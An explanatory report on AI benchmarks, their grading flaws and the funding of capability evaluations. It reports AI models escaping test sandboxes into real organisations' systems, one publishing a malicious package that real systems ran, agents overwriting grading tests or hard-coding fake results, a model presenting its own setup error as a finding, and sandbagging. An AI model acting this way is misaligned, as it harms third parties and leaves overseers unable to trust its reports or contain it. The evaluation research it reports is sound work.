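Ranges have also been getting too easy for new models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed every range the UK institute had. The institute also estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but it is unclear by how much because they had saturated those tests as well. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on the general problem: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

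Tests based on real software currently leave more room to measure differences between models. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an agent gets a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of them in one attempt each, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, whereas Cybench could not distinguish the two models. But even a large test can be uninformative if most successes rely on the same flaws. Anthropic's Firefox test consisted of 250 runs from 50 different starting points, but nearly all of the successful runs used the same two bugs. The company had to create a second version without those bugs to find out whether the model could use others. Mythos Preview could, and used four distinct bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

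More realistic tests have also become more dangerous to run. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a CyberGym evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges from an outside testing firm. They had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

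In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The UK institute had similar trouble in the same month, and told OpenAI about 19 events in its own cyber ranges in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two of them involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now thinks test environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

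## Did the benchmarks measure real ability and settle the disputes?

Open Philanthropy wanted high scores on the benchmarks it requested in 2023 to change sceptics' minds and low scores to reassure people who were worried. This requires scores that reflect what agents can do and that both sides accept as evidence. The funded benchmarks have a mixed record on accuracy, and there is little sign that they brought people's views closer together.

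### How often was the grading wrong?

The most systematic audit came from a team led by Daniel Kang's group, which had built CVE-Bench. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and examined ten of them closely. They argue that a score means what it seems to mean only if two equivalences hold:

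$$\text{agent has the ability} \iff \text{agent completes the task} \iff \text{grader passes it}.$$

Zhu and colleagues call the first equivalence task validity. It fails if an agent can complete the task through a shortcut, or if a fault in the task stops a capable agent from completing it. The second is outcome validity, which fails if the grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work. They turned these two conditions, plus standards for reporting results, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They gave each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied, then ran experiments to see how much the faults they found affected scores.

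Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. The table shows some of the faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent passes the impossible tasks by doing nothing | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade its work | A score of 100% is possible without doing any job |
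| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use, Chrome section) | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena (web errands) | The grader accepts padded answers and some empty ones | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

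τ-bench shows how easily such a fault can arise. Some of its customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. But an agent that never responds leaves it unchanged too. This idle agent outscored one built on GPT-4o, which completed 35% of the airline tasks.

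The first two figures in the table show what an idle or cheating agent could get, which is an upper limit on the damage if honest agents don't use the loophole. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying because they come from real attempts at the tasks. The ten benchmarks were among the most widely used in the field, so they may not be typical of the rest.

Small scoring errors can change many rankings when models' scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software-repair test, earlier researchers found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect repairs. Zhu and colleagues report that, as a result, 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong.

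### Cybench and CVE-Bench

Cybench, one of the ten benchmarks audited, satisfied all twelve of the checks on tasks and grading that applied to it. An agent can't easily guess the secret string it has to find, each task has a working solution, and the agent has no direct access to the machine that holds the answer. Percy Liang, whose group built Cybench, co-wrote the audit, but most of these checks are matters of fact that anyone can verify.

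Cybench satisfied nine of the thirteen reporting checks. It had no protection against models learning its solutions in training and no plan to replace its tasks over time, both of which affect how long a benchmark remains useful. It also did not report statistical uncertainty or a score for a trivial agent, such as the idle one that exposed flaws in τ-bench.

This is good evidence that a Cybench score correctly counts the challenges an agent has solved. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent that can solve contest challenges is dangerous, which was the main doubt about the benchmark from the start. Builders who follow the checklist explain how their tasks relate to the ability they want to measure, but the checklist can't establish that their explanation is right.

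CVE-Bench did worse when its own builders applied the checklist. One attack it tests is time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker slips a command into a database query telling the database to pause if a guess is true. A slow reply confirms the guess. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without having run, so agents could pass by putting the word "SLEEP" anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues report that this flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

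Another of the eight goals was to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so the agent, which was on the same network, could pass by contacting it directly. The builders became suspicious when agents passed this check in every trial run. Blocking the direct route lowered success rates by 10 points.

The 32.5-point overestimate is hard to reconcile with the original CVE-Bench paper, where the best agent scored at most 25%, because a score can't be inflated by more than its own value. The figure presumably comes from stronger agents or a different version of the benchmark. The fault was serious either way, because a false pass on a hacking test can be mistaken for evidence that an agent is dangerous.

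Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the audit and the two hacking benchmarks, which is some reason to discount the favourable result for Cybench. The criticism of CVE-Bench does not raise the same concern, because the critics were describing their own mistakes.

### Reading the logs

A checklist can reveal a shortcut, but finding out whether agents take it requires looking at what they did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes the largest attempt to do this, by a Princeton-led team that also had funding from Open Philanthropy. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models in the same scaffold, so most published comparisons had mixed differences between models with differences between scaffolds.

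The team then used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On CORE-Bench, the Princeton test of reproducing published research, several agents reproduced nothing and instead wrote a plausible-looking result straight into their code. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases.

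Other problems made agents look worse than they were. In about 40% of the failed runs, the agent hit at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of these runs may have failed for other reasons, so 40% is better read as an upper limit on the share of failures that the environment caused. In more than 60% of failures on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent gave an answer that broke an explicit instruction. Some of those agents may have done the work but received no credit for it, though following instructions is part of most jobs.

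The team also used the logs to find a mistake that it could not have found from the scores. An official scaffold for τ-bench included worked examples to guide the agent, and some of them were actual tasks from the test. The team noticed this only after paying for the runs, and threw the results away.

How much do such errors distort a score? Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $a$ the chance that the grader passes a failed attempt, and $b$ the chance that it fails a successful one. The reported score is

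$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

If a benchmark wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones, an agent that really succeeds 5% of the time scores 9.5%, nearly double its true rate, while an agent that succeeds 95% of the time scores 90.5%. Wrongful passes matter most for weak agents, and wrongful failures matter most for strong ones. This fits what happened with CORE-Bench, where the grading errors became obvious only after a model had become good at the tasks. For safety testing, wrongful failures are probably worse, because they can make a capable model appear to lack a dangerous ability.

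Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure what happens when an agent fails, so two agents with the same score could be very different to employ. Most benchmarks give zero both to an agent that admits it can't find an answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details while trying. In the Princeton team's tests of flight booking, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card.

### From scores to work

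Randomised trials measure usefulness more directly than benchmarks do. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers took longer over items on their own to-do lists when they could use AI than when they couldn't. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the trial was the first of its kind, or at least the largest and best, and that she didn't expect the slowdown to last.

The result is compatible with good benchmark scores. Suppose a developer would need time $T$ for a task, and spends time $c$ explaining it to an AI tool and checking the result. If the tool succeeds with probability $q$ and the developer otherwise starts again from scratch, the expected time is

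$$c + (1-q)T,$$

which is longer than $T$ whenever $c > qT$. A tool that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks therefore wastes time if explaining and checking take more than an hour. A benchmark measures something like $q$ and ignores $c$. As $q$ rises, the same overhead matters less, so Cotra's expectation was reasonable.

The research group Epoch AI tried to measure the gap for its own staff's work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It gave six models tasks that its employees regularly do, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

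All the submissions would have gone back for revision if a person had handed them in, so the result doesn't mean that 65% of the work is automatic. Some of the mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Anyone who read only its conclusion would have been misled, and checking it would have required redoing part of the experiment.

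In November, Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Even these benchmark leaders weren't good enough to replace Epoch AI's staff on these tasks.

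Universal failure on these tasks is limited evidence about office work, because one organisation's tasks are a narrow sample. In October, Epoch AI had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. The organisation now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, however much of the original work models have taken over.

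Tests like this are expensive because people have to grade them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text problems that experts can solve in a few hours, with answers that are easy to mark. It argues that models now do too well on such benchmarks, so builders have to give up at least one of these features. For hard-to-mark work, it suggests using existing judges. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and law reviews or writing contests could do something similar. The 2023 call had also encouraged human grading, but most of the benchmarks it produced relied on programs to grade answers.

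### What would change Cotra's and Narayanan's minds?

Cotra led the 2023 call and Arvind Narayanan led one of the projects it funded, but they disagree about how suddenly AI will change the world. This makes them a good test case for whether benchmarks can settle arguments. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025, they asked each other what evidence would matter.

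Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. To handle unusual cases, an agent has to learn from real failures in real organisations, and people are reluctant to be experimented on where mistakes have serious consequences. He therefore expects change to come gradually, over decades, with time to respond. Cotra worries that companies will train agents mostly on games, code and their own internal work, and use them mostly to build better AI. If skills learned that way carry over to everything else, the outside world may see only modest products until very capable systems arrive.

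Narayanan named several things that would be persuasive. One was an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Another was a general assistant in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it. A third was a practical skill that developers had produced almost entirely in the laboratory, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Evidence that AI companies were handing broad decisions to their own systems would also substantially change Narayanan's views.

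Almost none of this is a benchmark score. Narayanan thinks it is hard to measure reliability and the consequences of errors with benchmarks alone. He wants more evidence that falls between benchmarks and personal impressions, such as trials that give some people a tool and withhold it from others. Cotra wanted a measure of how well models learn new skills from little data, because she thought that ability might solve the reliability problem. But outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't easily tell whether it learned a skill during the test or already had it.

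Their exchange about escape is a particular problem for the original plan. In the 2023 follow-up project, the best crux came from tests of whether AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown. Narayanan said people should assume, partly as a precaution, that every model can escape and copy itself, and should build defences that don't depend on escape being hard. A high score on such a test would change very little about what someone with that view thinks should be done.

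Running a business is also a bad yardstick because success depends on doing better than competitors, and an AI that everyone has gives nobody an edge. Cotra gave a similar example from software. If researchers track the share of open problems that AI solves instead of people, developers will use AI to clear the problems it can solve, leaving those it can't. For the same reason, Narayanan wanted hacking tests to measure the contest between attack and defence, whereas Cybench measures only attack. He regretted that the US defence research agency DARPA had never repeated its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked and defended one another.

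Cotra and Narayanan came closest to agreement on policy. Cotra asked what Narayanan would do if a randomised trial found that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would prefer to control the necessary materials, but accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and a pause would actually keep the ability from attackers. Both also strongly supported making companies reveal more about how they use AI internally, though they expected quite different results.

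### Did forecasts converge?

In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a disagreement that years of argument had not settled. Some informed people expect AI to add about 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others think growth could reach 1,000% a year or more. The first group relies on the last 150 years, when electricity, computers and other technologies arrived without pushing growth in the richest economies much above 2%. The second group sees accelerating growth over the last 10,000 years and argues that growth could accelerate again if machines can build more machines.

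Cotra thinks each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. The slower camp has seen many people predict revolutions that never showed up in the statistics, while the faster camp has heard many vague appeals to bottlenecks that look surmountable on inspection. Cotra leans towards the faster view and doubts that she can describe the dispute with perfect balance. Still, her account helps explain why a benchmark score might not change anyone's mind. An agent that passes a two-hour programming task would impress both sides, but neither has said that it couldn't happen.

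People can also keep their views after a success by changing what it means. On a panel that included Cotra, the moderator defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can do everything humans can, and about seven of the ten speakers expected it by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked about the tension between these answers, some of them switched to a weaker definition and said that such AI more or less existed already.

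The expert panel that Open Philanthropy funded through its companion call is most likely the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in successive waves. Following the same people is a better way to detect convergence than comparing separate surveys, because a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered.

Forecasts of catastrophe still "vary wildly", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the panel's ninth wave, experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute contrasts this with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between the numbers.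 The panel's lower forecasts don't show that experts have become less worried since the 2022 tournament, because the 12% that experts gave then covered the whole period to 2100 and came from a different group.

There is better evidence about short-run forecasts, and it shows that most groups underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months.

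These errors should have changed the minds of sceptics about near-term AI ability, and quite possibly did for some. But the people who worry most about AI aren't mainly worried about the next 18 months, and the people who worry least often accept that AI will become very capable. The other half of the funder's test, whether years of low scores would reassure people, was hardly tried, since scores on Cybench, for example, stayed low for less than two years.

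### What the imperfect tests got right

The strongest defence of the benchmarks is that errors distort a score more than they distort a trend. If the two grading error rates stay the same while a model's true success rate rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the formula above gives

$$r_2 - r_1 = (1-a-b)(p_2-p_1).$$

If a benchmark marks 5% of successes as failures and 5% of failures as successes, the reported improvement is 90% of the true one. A tester would slightly underestimate the progress but get its direction right. A benchmark whose tasks are somewhat easier than real work would also show the right direction, as long as the tasks draw on the same skills.

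This defence fails if error rates change with the model. A stronger agent is better at finding a loophole like the one in SWE-Lancer, so its score may rise partly because it cheats more effectively. Hong and colleagues point out that companies may also train models for a popular test. Loopholes are less of a concern for Cybench, given its clean audit, and the rise in its scores fits what testers saw on private challenges and later on real software. The trend is harder to interpret for office work, where the abilities measured overlap less with the useful ones.

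Dismissing the trends entirely because the tests behind them were flawed would still have been a mistake. In March 2025, Todd estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Those estimates turned out too low, and a reader who had ignored the trends would have been further off.

How accurate a benchmark needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A manager who wants to replace an employee needs to know whether the agent meets the full standard, and a benchmark with a 5% grading error and tidy tasks can't show that. A government deciding whether to hire specialists in AI-assisted hacking mainly needs to know that the ability is growing, and roughly how fast. The scores from 2024 onwards were good enough for that, even though the tests used different scaffolds, attempt limits and task lists.

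## How did later calls differ from the first?

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better capability evaluations. By then, governments had used LAB-Bench and Cybench to test new models, so the first call had met a need. But Coefficient Giving noted that some existing benchmarks, including LAB-Bench, were at or near saturation.

The 2023 call aimed to settle an argument about where AI was heading. By 2025, companies and governments were making plans that relied on test results, and the funder doubted that the tests were good enough for that. It thought that tests of dangerous abilities were too easy and covered too few of the risks. Evaluators could measure what a current model did but struggled to predict what the next one would do. Outside testers already worked in a rush with limited access, and the funder expected their access to shrink as companies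 tightened security.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Usual grant | $300,000 to $3 million | $200,000 to $5 million |
| Subject of the tests | Consequential work of any kind | Abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours for a typical expert | Days for a world-class expert |
| Gradually rising scores | One of three main criteria | Preferred but optional |
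| Recommended software | METR's task standard | Inspect, from the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Research other than benchmarks | Separate companion call | Two of the call's three parts |

### Harder tests of more dangerous abilities

Legal work and chemistry could qualify in 2023. In 2025, the funder named four abilities it particularly wanted to measure:

- **AI research and development.** An agent that could do the work of top AI researchers might speed up progress beyond society's ability to adapt.
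- **Adapting to unfamiliar opponents.** A system that had escaped human control would need to find winning strategies in situations nobody had trained it for. Tests could use new games, cyber threats or competition for real resources.
- **Undermining oversight.** This includes scheming against the people in charge, persuading them, and situational awareness, such as recognising that one is being tested.
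- **Hacking.** The funder wanted tests of the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from studying a target to stealing its data or damaging it. Scores should relate to what particular kinds of attacker can do. A government would learn more from hearing that a model matches a small criminal gang than from hearing that it scored 45%.

Biological weapons are not on the list, although they were central to Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench. Applicants could propose tests of other abilities if they explained how each one was necessary for a specific catastrophe. The funder also expected skill at AI research to be an early sign of skill at other research, including weapons development. AI research gives quick feedback, needs little physical work and has plenty of training data, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it. These are decent reasons to expect an early warning, but they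 also suggest that the warning could come years before a model is of any use in a biology laboratory.

The funder preferred tests of a specific dangerous ability to tests of the general skills behind it. It favored a hacking test over a programming test, and a test of the hardest step in an attack over both. Builders could use short subtasks to tell weak models apart, but had to reserve high scores for models that worked out the subtasks and chained them together by themselves. Cybench's guided mode, in which the questions point to the next step, would not have met this requirement.

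The funder dropped gradually rising scores from its main criteria without giving a reason. Perhaps it cared more about what a top score would prove, since it now wanted tests that could rule risks in.

The demand for longer tasks arose because models were improving quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best earlier model had scored 56%. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.7%, compared with 69.7% for experts with PhDs. But long tasks make human comparisons expensive. If a benchmark had 20 tasks of five days each, paying three experts $1,500 a day each to try every task would cost $450,000 before anyone tested a model. That is more than the smallest grant available under either call.

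Benchmark builders also had to withhold a representative set of private tasks and report how differently models scored on the public ones. If a model does much better on the public tasks, it has probably seen them or something similar in training. Unfortunately, this check works badly on small benchmarks. With $n$ public and $n$ private tasks, and a true success rate of 50% on both, the standard error of the difference is

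$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

With 20 public and 20 private tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference in scores is 31 percentage points, so a model could gain 20 points from memorised answers without anyone being able to tell. Tasks that take experts days are hard to produce in large numbers, so requiring them makes a private set less useful for detecting memorisation.

### From snapshots to predictions

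The part on evaluation science was more open-ended, and proposals didn't have to concern catastrophic risks as long as the methods might transfer to them. One aim was to predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones. Coefficient Giving cites work on "observational scaling laws", which found that models' results on many benchmarks reduce to three underlying components. Each component $z_i$ rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power $C$ that went into training:

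$$z_i = a_i + b_i \log C, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

If this holds for the next generation of models, a tester could estimate the three components from quick benchmarks and use them to guess the result of a hacking test that takes weeks to run. A surprising benchmark result would be a reason to run the hacking test early.

However, a model can improve without any change in $C$ when developers and users add tools, write better prompts or fine-tune it after its main training. The funder calls these "post-training enhancements" and wanted to know how much each kind adds, how to measure the effort behind it, and when an advance should trigger a new round of testing. The evidence it cites is inconsistent, so a rule of thumb from one model may be wrong for the next. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while improvements to the agent scaffold built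 around it made no statistically significant difference. But scaffold changes significantly improved METR's results with OpenAI's o1-preview.

Another open problem was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer might train a model to fail a dangerous-capability test, or a model might hold back on its own. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether a model is holding back or lacks the ability.

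Researchers have studied how to recover hidden abilities using password-locked models. They train a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a secret password, then ask other people to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers. Coefficient Giving reports that fine-tuning can recover it efficiently. That is encouraging, but a password-locked model doesn't resist these attempts. A model that actively hid its abilities might be harder to unlock, and nobody would know in advance what it could do.

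The funder also suggested paying bounties to anyone who could get a model to score higher than its developer reported. If an outsider gets a much higher score, the company's testers evidently didn't try hard enough. This seems a cheap and rather good way to discourage weak testing, though it only works once outsiders have access to the model.

### What outside testers need

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. Ordinary access lets them send prompts and read the replies. They may also want a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, permission to fine-tune the model, a view of its internal calculations, or the weights themselves. The right level depends on the question. Testing how well a model hacks requires a version that doesn't keep refusing, and the work on password-locked models suggests that testers need to fine-tune a model before they can rule out sandbagging.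 Each further level of access also increases the risk that someone will steal the model or that a careless insider will leak it.

The funder asked applicants to work out the minimum access testers need to support different kinds of safety claim, and how testers could work inside companies that defend themselves against very capable attackers. It was also interested in models that companies use only internally, legal protection for testers, and rules about who has the right to test what. Few of these questions have a technical answer, so lawyers and policy researchers could apply too.

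A more ambitious idea was for a developer to run an outsider's test on its own computers and prove that it had done so honestly, so that the outsider wouldn't need direct access. The funder named three technologies that might allow this: secure hardware, encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Open Philanthropy gave Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois $615,000 over two years to develop zero-knowledge proofs for outside evaluations.

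### How to prove a test score

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme that Kang and colleagues proposed for this in 2022. Suppose a developer claims that its secret model scores at least 90% on a test.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model. This is a short string computed from the weights. It doesn't reveal them, but nobody could feasibly find different weights that produce the same string.
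2. The tester publishes a commitment to the test questions.
3. Both sides deposit money with a neutral party.
4. The tester reveals the questions, and the developer runs the model on them.
5. The developer produces a proof that the committed model reached the claimed accuracy. If it can't, it loses its deposit. If it can, the tester pays for the service.

The order matters because a developer that saw the questions before committing to a model could train one on the answers. The tester also has to commit to the questions, or it could switch to impossible ones to avoid paying.

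The last step is the difficult one. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a system that does it for many kinds of model. The system converts the model's numbers into whole numbers, commits to the values that enter and leave each layer, and proves that each small operation in between was correct. It then folds most of these proofs together to keep the final proof short.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose the developer claims that $AB^{\top} = C$, where all three matrices are secret. Rather than check every entry of $C$, the system picks two random numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and checks a single equation:

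$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i \alpha^i A_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_k \beta^k B_{kj}\Big) = \sum_{i,k} \alpha^i \beta^k C_{ik}.$$

If $C$ is correct, this is true for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If even one entry is wrong, it is true for only a tiny fraction of the possible choices, of which there are about $2^{254}$ for each number. The cryptography lets a verifier check the equation using the commitments, without seeing the matrices. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

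The proof is about a slightly rounded copy of the model, but the rounding makes little difference to the results. An image classifier that normally classifies 76.5% of images correctly got 76.0% right in ZKTorch's version.

Computing time is a much bigger problem. Chen and colleagues needed 2,645 seconds, or about 44 minutes, to prove that Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, had correctly processed one token (a word or part of a word). Checking the proof took 100 seconds. They estimate that a general-purpose proof system could need hundreds of hours for a similar calculation, so this was a large improvement. But an agent that tries to break into a server might easily write 10,000 tokens. Proving one such attempt would take 306 days at this rate, and the leading models are far larger than Llama 2.

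That figure is pessimistic, because newer systems can prove a whole generated sequence at once instead of starting again for every token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a narrower proof that a hidden model reaches a claimed value on texts supplied for the evaluation. Users of the result can check it without computers as powerful as the developer's. But a single measure of how well a model handles fixed texts tests far less than an agent evaluation would. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered proofs of this kind, and concluded that the overhead for leading models was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

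### What a valid proof leaves out

Even a free and instant proof couldn't show that the questions measured anything important or that the developer tried to get the model's best performance. An agent's score also depends on web pages, simulated machines and other software outside the model, and the 2025 call listed the use of external tools as an unsolved problem. Buyers would also need some assurance that the model they use is the one that passed.

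*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system from Kang and others that does part of this. The developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then request any calculation on either. For example, a copyright holder could ask whether a particular book was in the training data. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The system hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged. Leading companies now tend to keep this secret, so the funder asked how costs would change if auditors weren't allowed to know it.

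Testers also need privacy, but Kang's 2022 scheme requires them to hand over their questions, which the developer can then use to train its next model. This conflicts with the requirement for private test sets in another part of the same call. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) surveyed methods for secure outside testing and found that they rarely considered the evaluator's privacy. Proofs like those in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) let a developer back up its published scores while keeping its weights private, but they don't protect the tester's privacy.

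Secure hardware may be more practical. The model and the test both go into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that neither side can look into. The chip runs the test, releases only the agreed result, and signs a statement of which program it ran. The test runs at closer to normal speed, and its questions can stay secret. OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, had already built a small demonstration when the call came out. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies mainly on mathematics. For testing a leading model in the next few years, that seems acceptable to many buyers but probably less so to rival governments.

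### What the second call paid for

A week before the deadline, Open Philanthropy had received many strong benchmark proposals but still wanted more on evaluation science and access. The companion call of 2023 had much the same problem. Poor publicity may have contributed slightly this time. One reader almost missed the announcement because a user who went by initials had posted it, and it looked like one person's reaction to the news.

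Open Philanthropy never published a total for the call. The award most clearly tied to it is $3,390,000 for UC Berkeley's hacking benchmark. According to Good Ventures, the grant runs for three years from June 2025, and Professor Dawn Song leads the project. The benchmark will cover the full kill chain, as the call requested. The grant is larger than any known grant from the 2023 call, but no benchmark clearly tied to it had appeared by late 2026. The three-year schedule is risky, given how quickly LAB-Bench and Cybench saturated.

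Kang's $615,000 grant probably came from the same call, since its subject closely matches the section on verification. ZKTorch, which acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support, is the most concrete result so far. It came out in July 2025, three months after the call closed, so some of the work must have started earlier. This grant, the two hacking grants from the first programme and the $680,000 from the AI governance call bring the total for Kang's projects to about $2.4 million. One group has built benchmarks, audited them, studied the theory behind them and worked on ways to verify the scores, all with money from one funder. The group is evidently productive, but the field would be healthier if more of the people who criticise benchmarks were independent of those who build them.

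Other grants addressed the same problems but had no clear link to the call. Good Ventures' *Francis Rhys Ward — AI Control Project* (2025) records $20,000 for a study of whether models can sandbag on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, or sabotage the results in other ways. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists a grant of $10 million over three years, twice the maximum the call had offered. The grant, awarded in September 2025, supports Canary, a project at the research organisation RAND to develop evaluation methods, test models for dangerous abilities and share the findings with policymakers.

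The RAND grant fits a move away from open competitions. Open Philanthropy had closed the evaluations call by 14 April 2025 and directed later applicants to its AI governance call, which also covered model evaluations. Coefficient Giving closed the governance call in January 2026, and its staff began seeking out projects themselves. This approach is faster and suits large institutions like RAND, but it makes it harder for people unknown to the staff to get funding. The chance for such people to get funding was one of the main attractions of the 2023 call.

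### METR's bounty for single tasks

Other funders had been buying evaluations differently. By early 2024, METR was paying members of the public for individual tasks. If METR developed an idea into a full specification, the person who submitted it got a one-in-ten chance of $200. METR paid $200 for an acceptable specification. For a finished, tested task, it paid three times the cost of hiring a person to do the task, plus a bonus for features such as originality. A task that would take a $100-an-hour programmer ten hours had a base price of $3,000, and a very good one might earn $4,500.

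A task can be cheap for a buyer that already has the staff and software to use it. At the base price, Open Philanthropy's $25 million would have bought more than 8,000 ten-hour tasks, though METR would never have found enough people to write that many. The comparison is also unfair to the universities, whose grants paid for running models and publishing the results as well.

METR wanted tasks that took a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that took more than 20. The tasks had to stay off the public web so that models couldn't train on them. Someone other than the task's author had to complete each one first, to catch ambiguous instructions and accidental shortcuts. METR's list of things to check includes several of the faults that Kang's group later found in well-known benchmarks.

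To avoid sudden jumps in scores, METR also wanted agents to get stuck for different reasons on different tasks. If every task involves logging in to a website, an agent that learns to log in may improve on all of them at once. Varying the obstacles takes less effort than giving partial credit, and it doesn't reward unfinished work.

METR focused on general ability, while Open Philanthropy's 2025 call favored tests tied to a specific threat. METR reasoned that an agent able to carry out all sorts of expert projects lasting several days would be hard to declare safe just by ruling out particular threats. Testing general ability catches dangers that nobody has thought of, while testing for a specific threat gives a government something more definite to act on. METR also avoided openly malicious tasks, because models tend to refuse them and the score then reflects their willingness to comply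 as much as their skill.

METR became best known for its 2025 estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Those estimates are based on a collection of tasks of this kind, but it is unclear how many came from the bounty.

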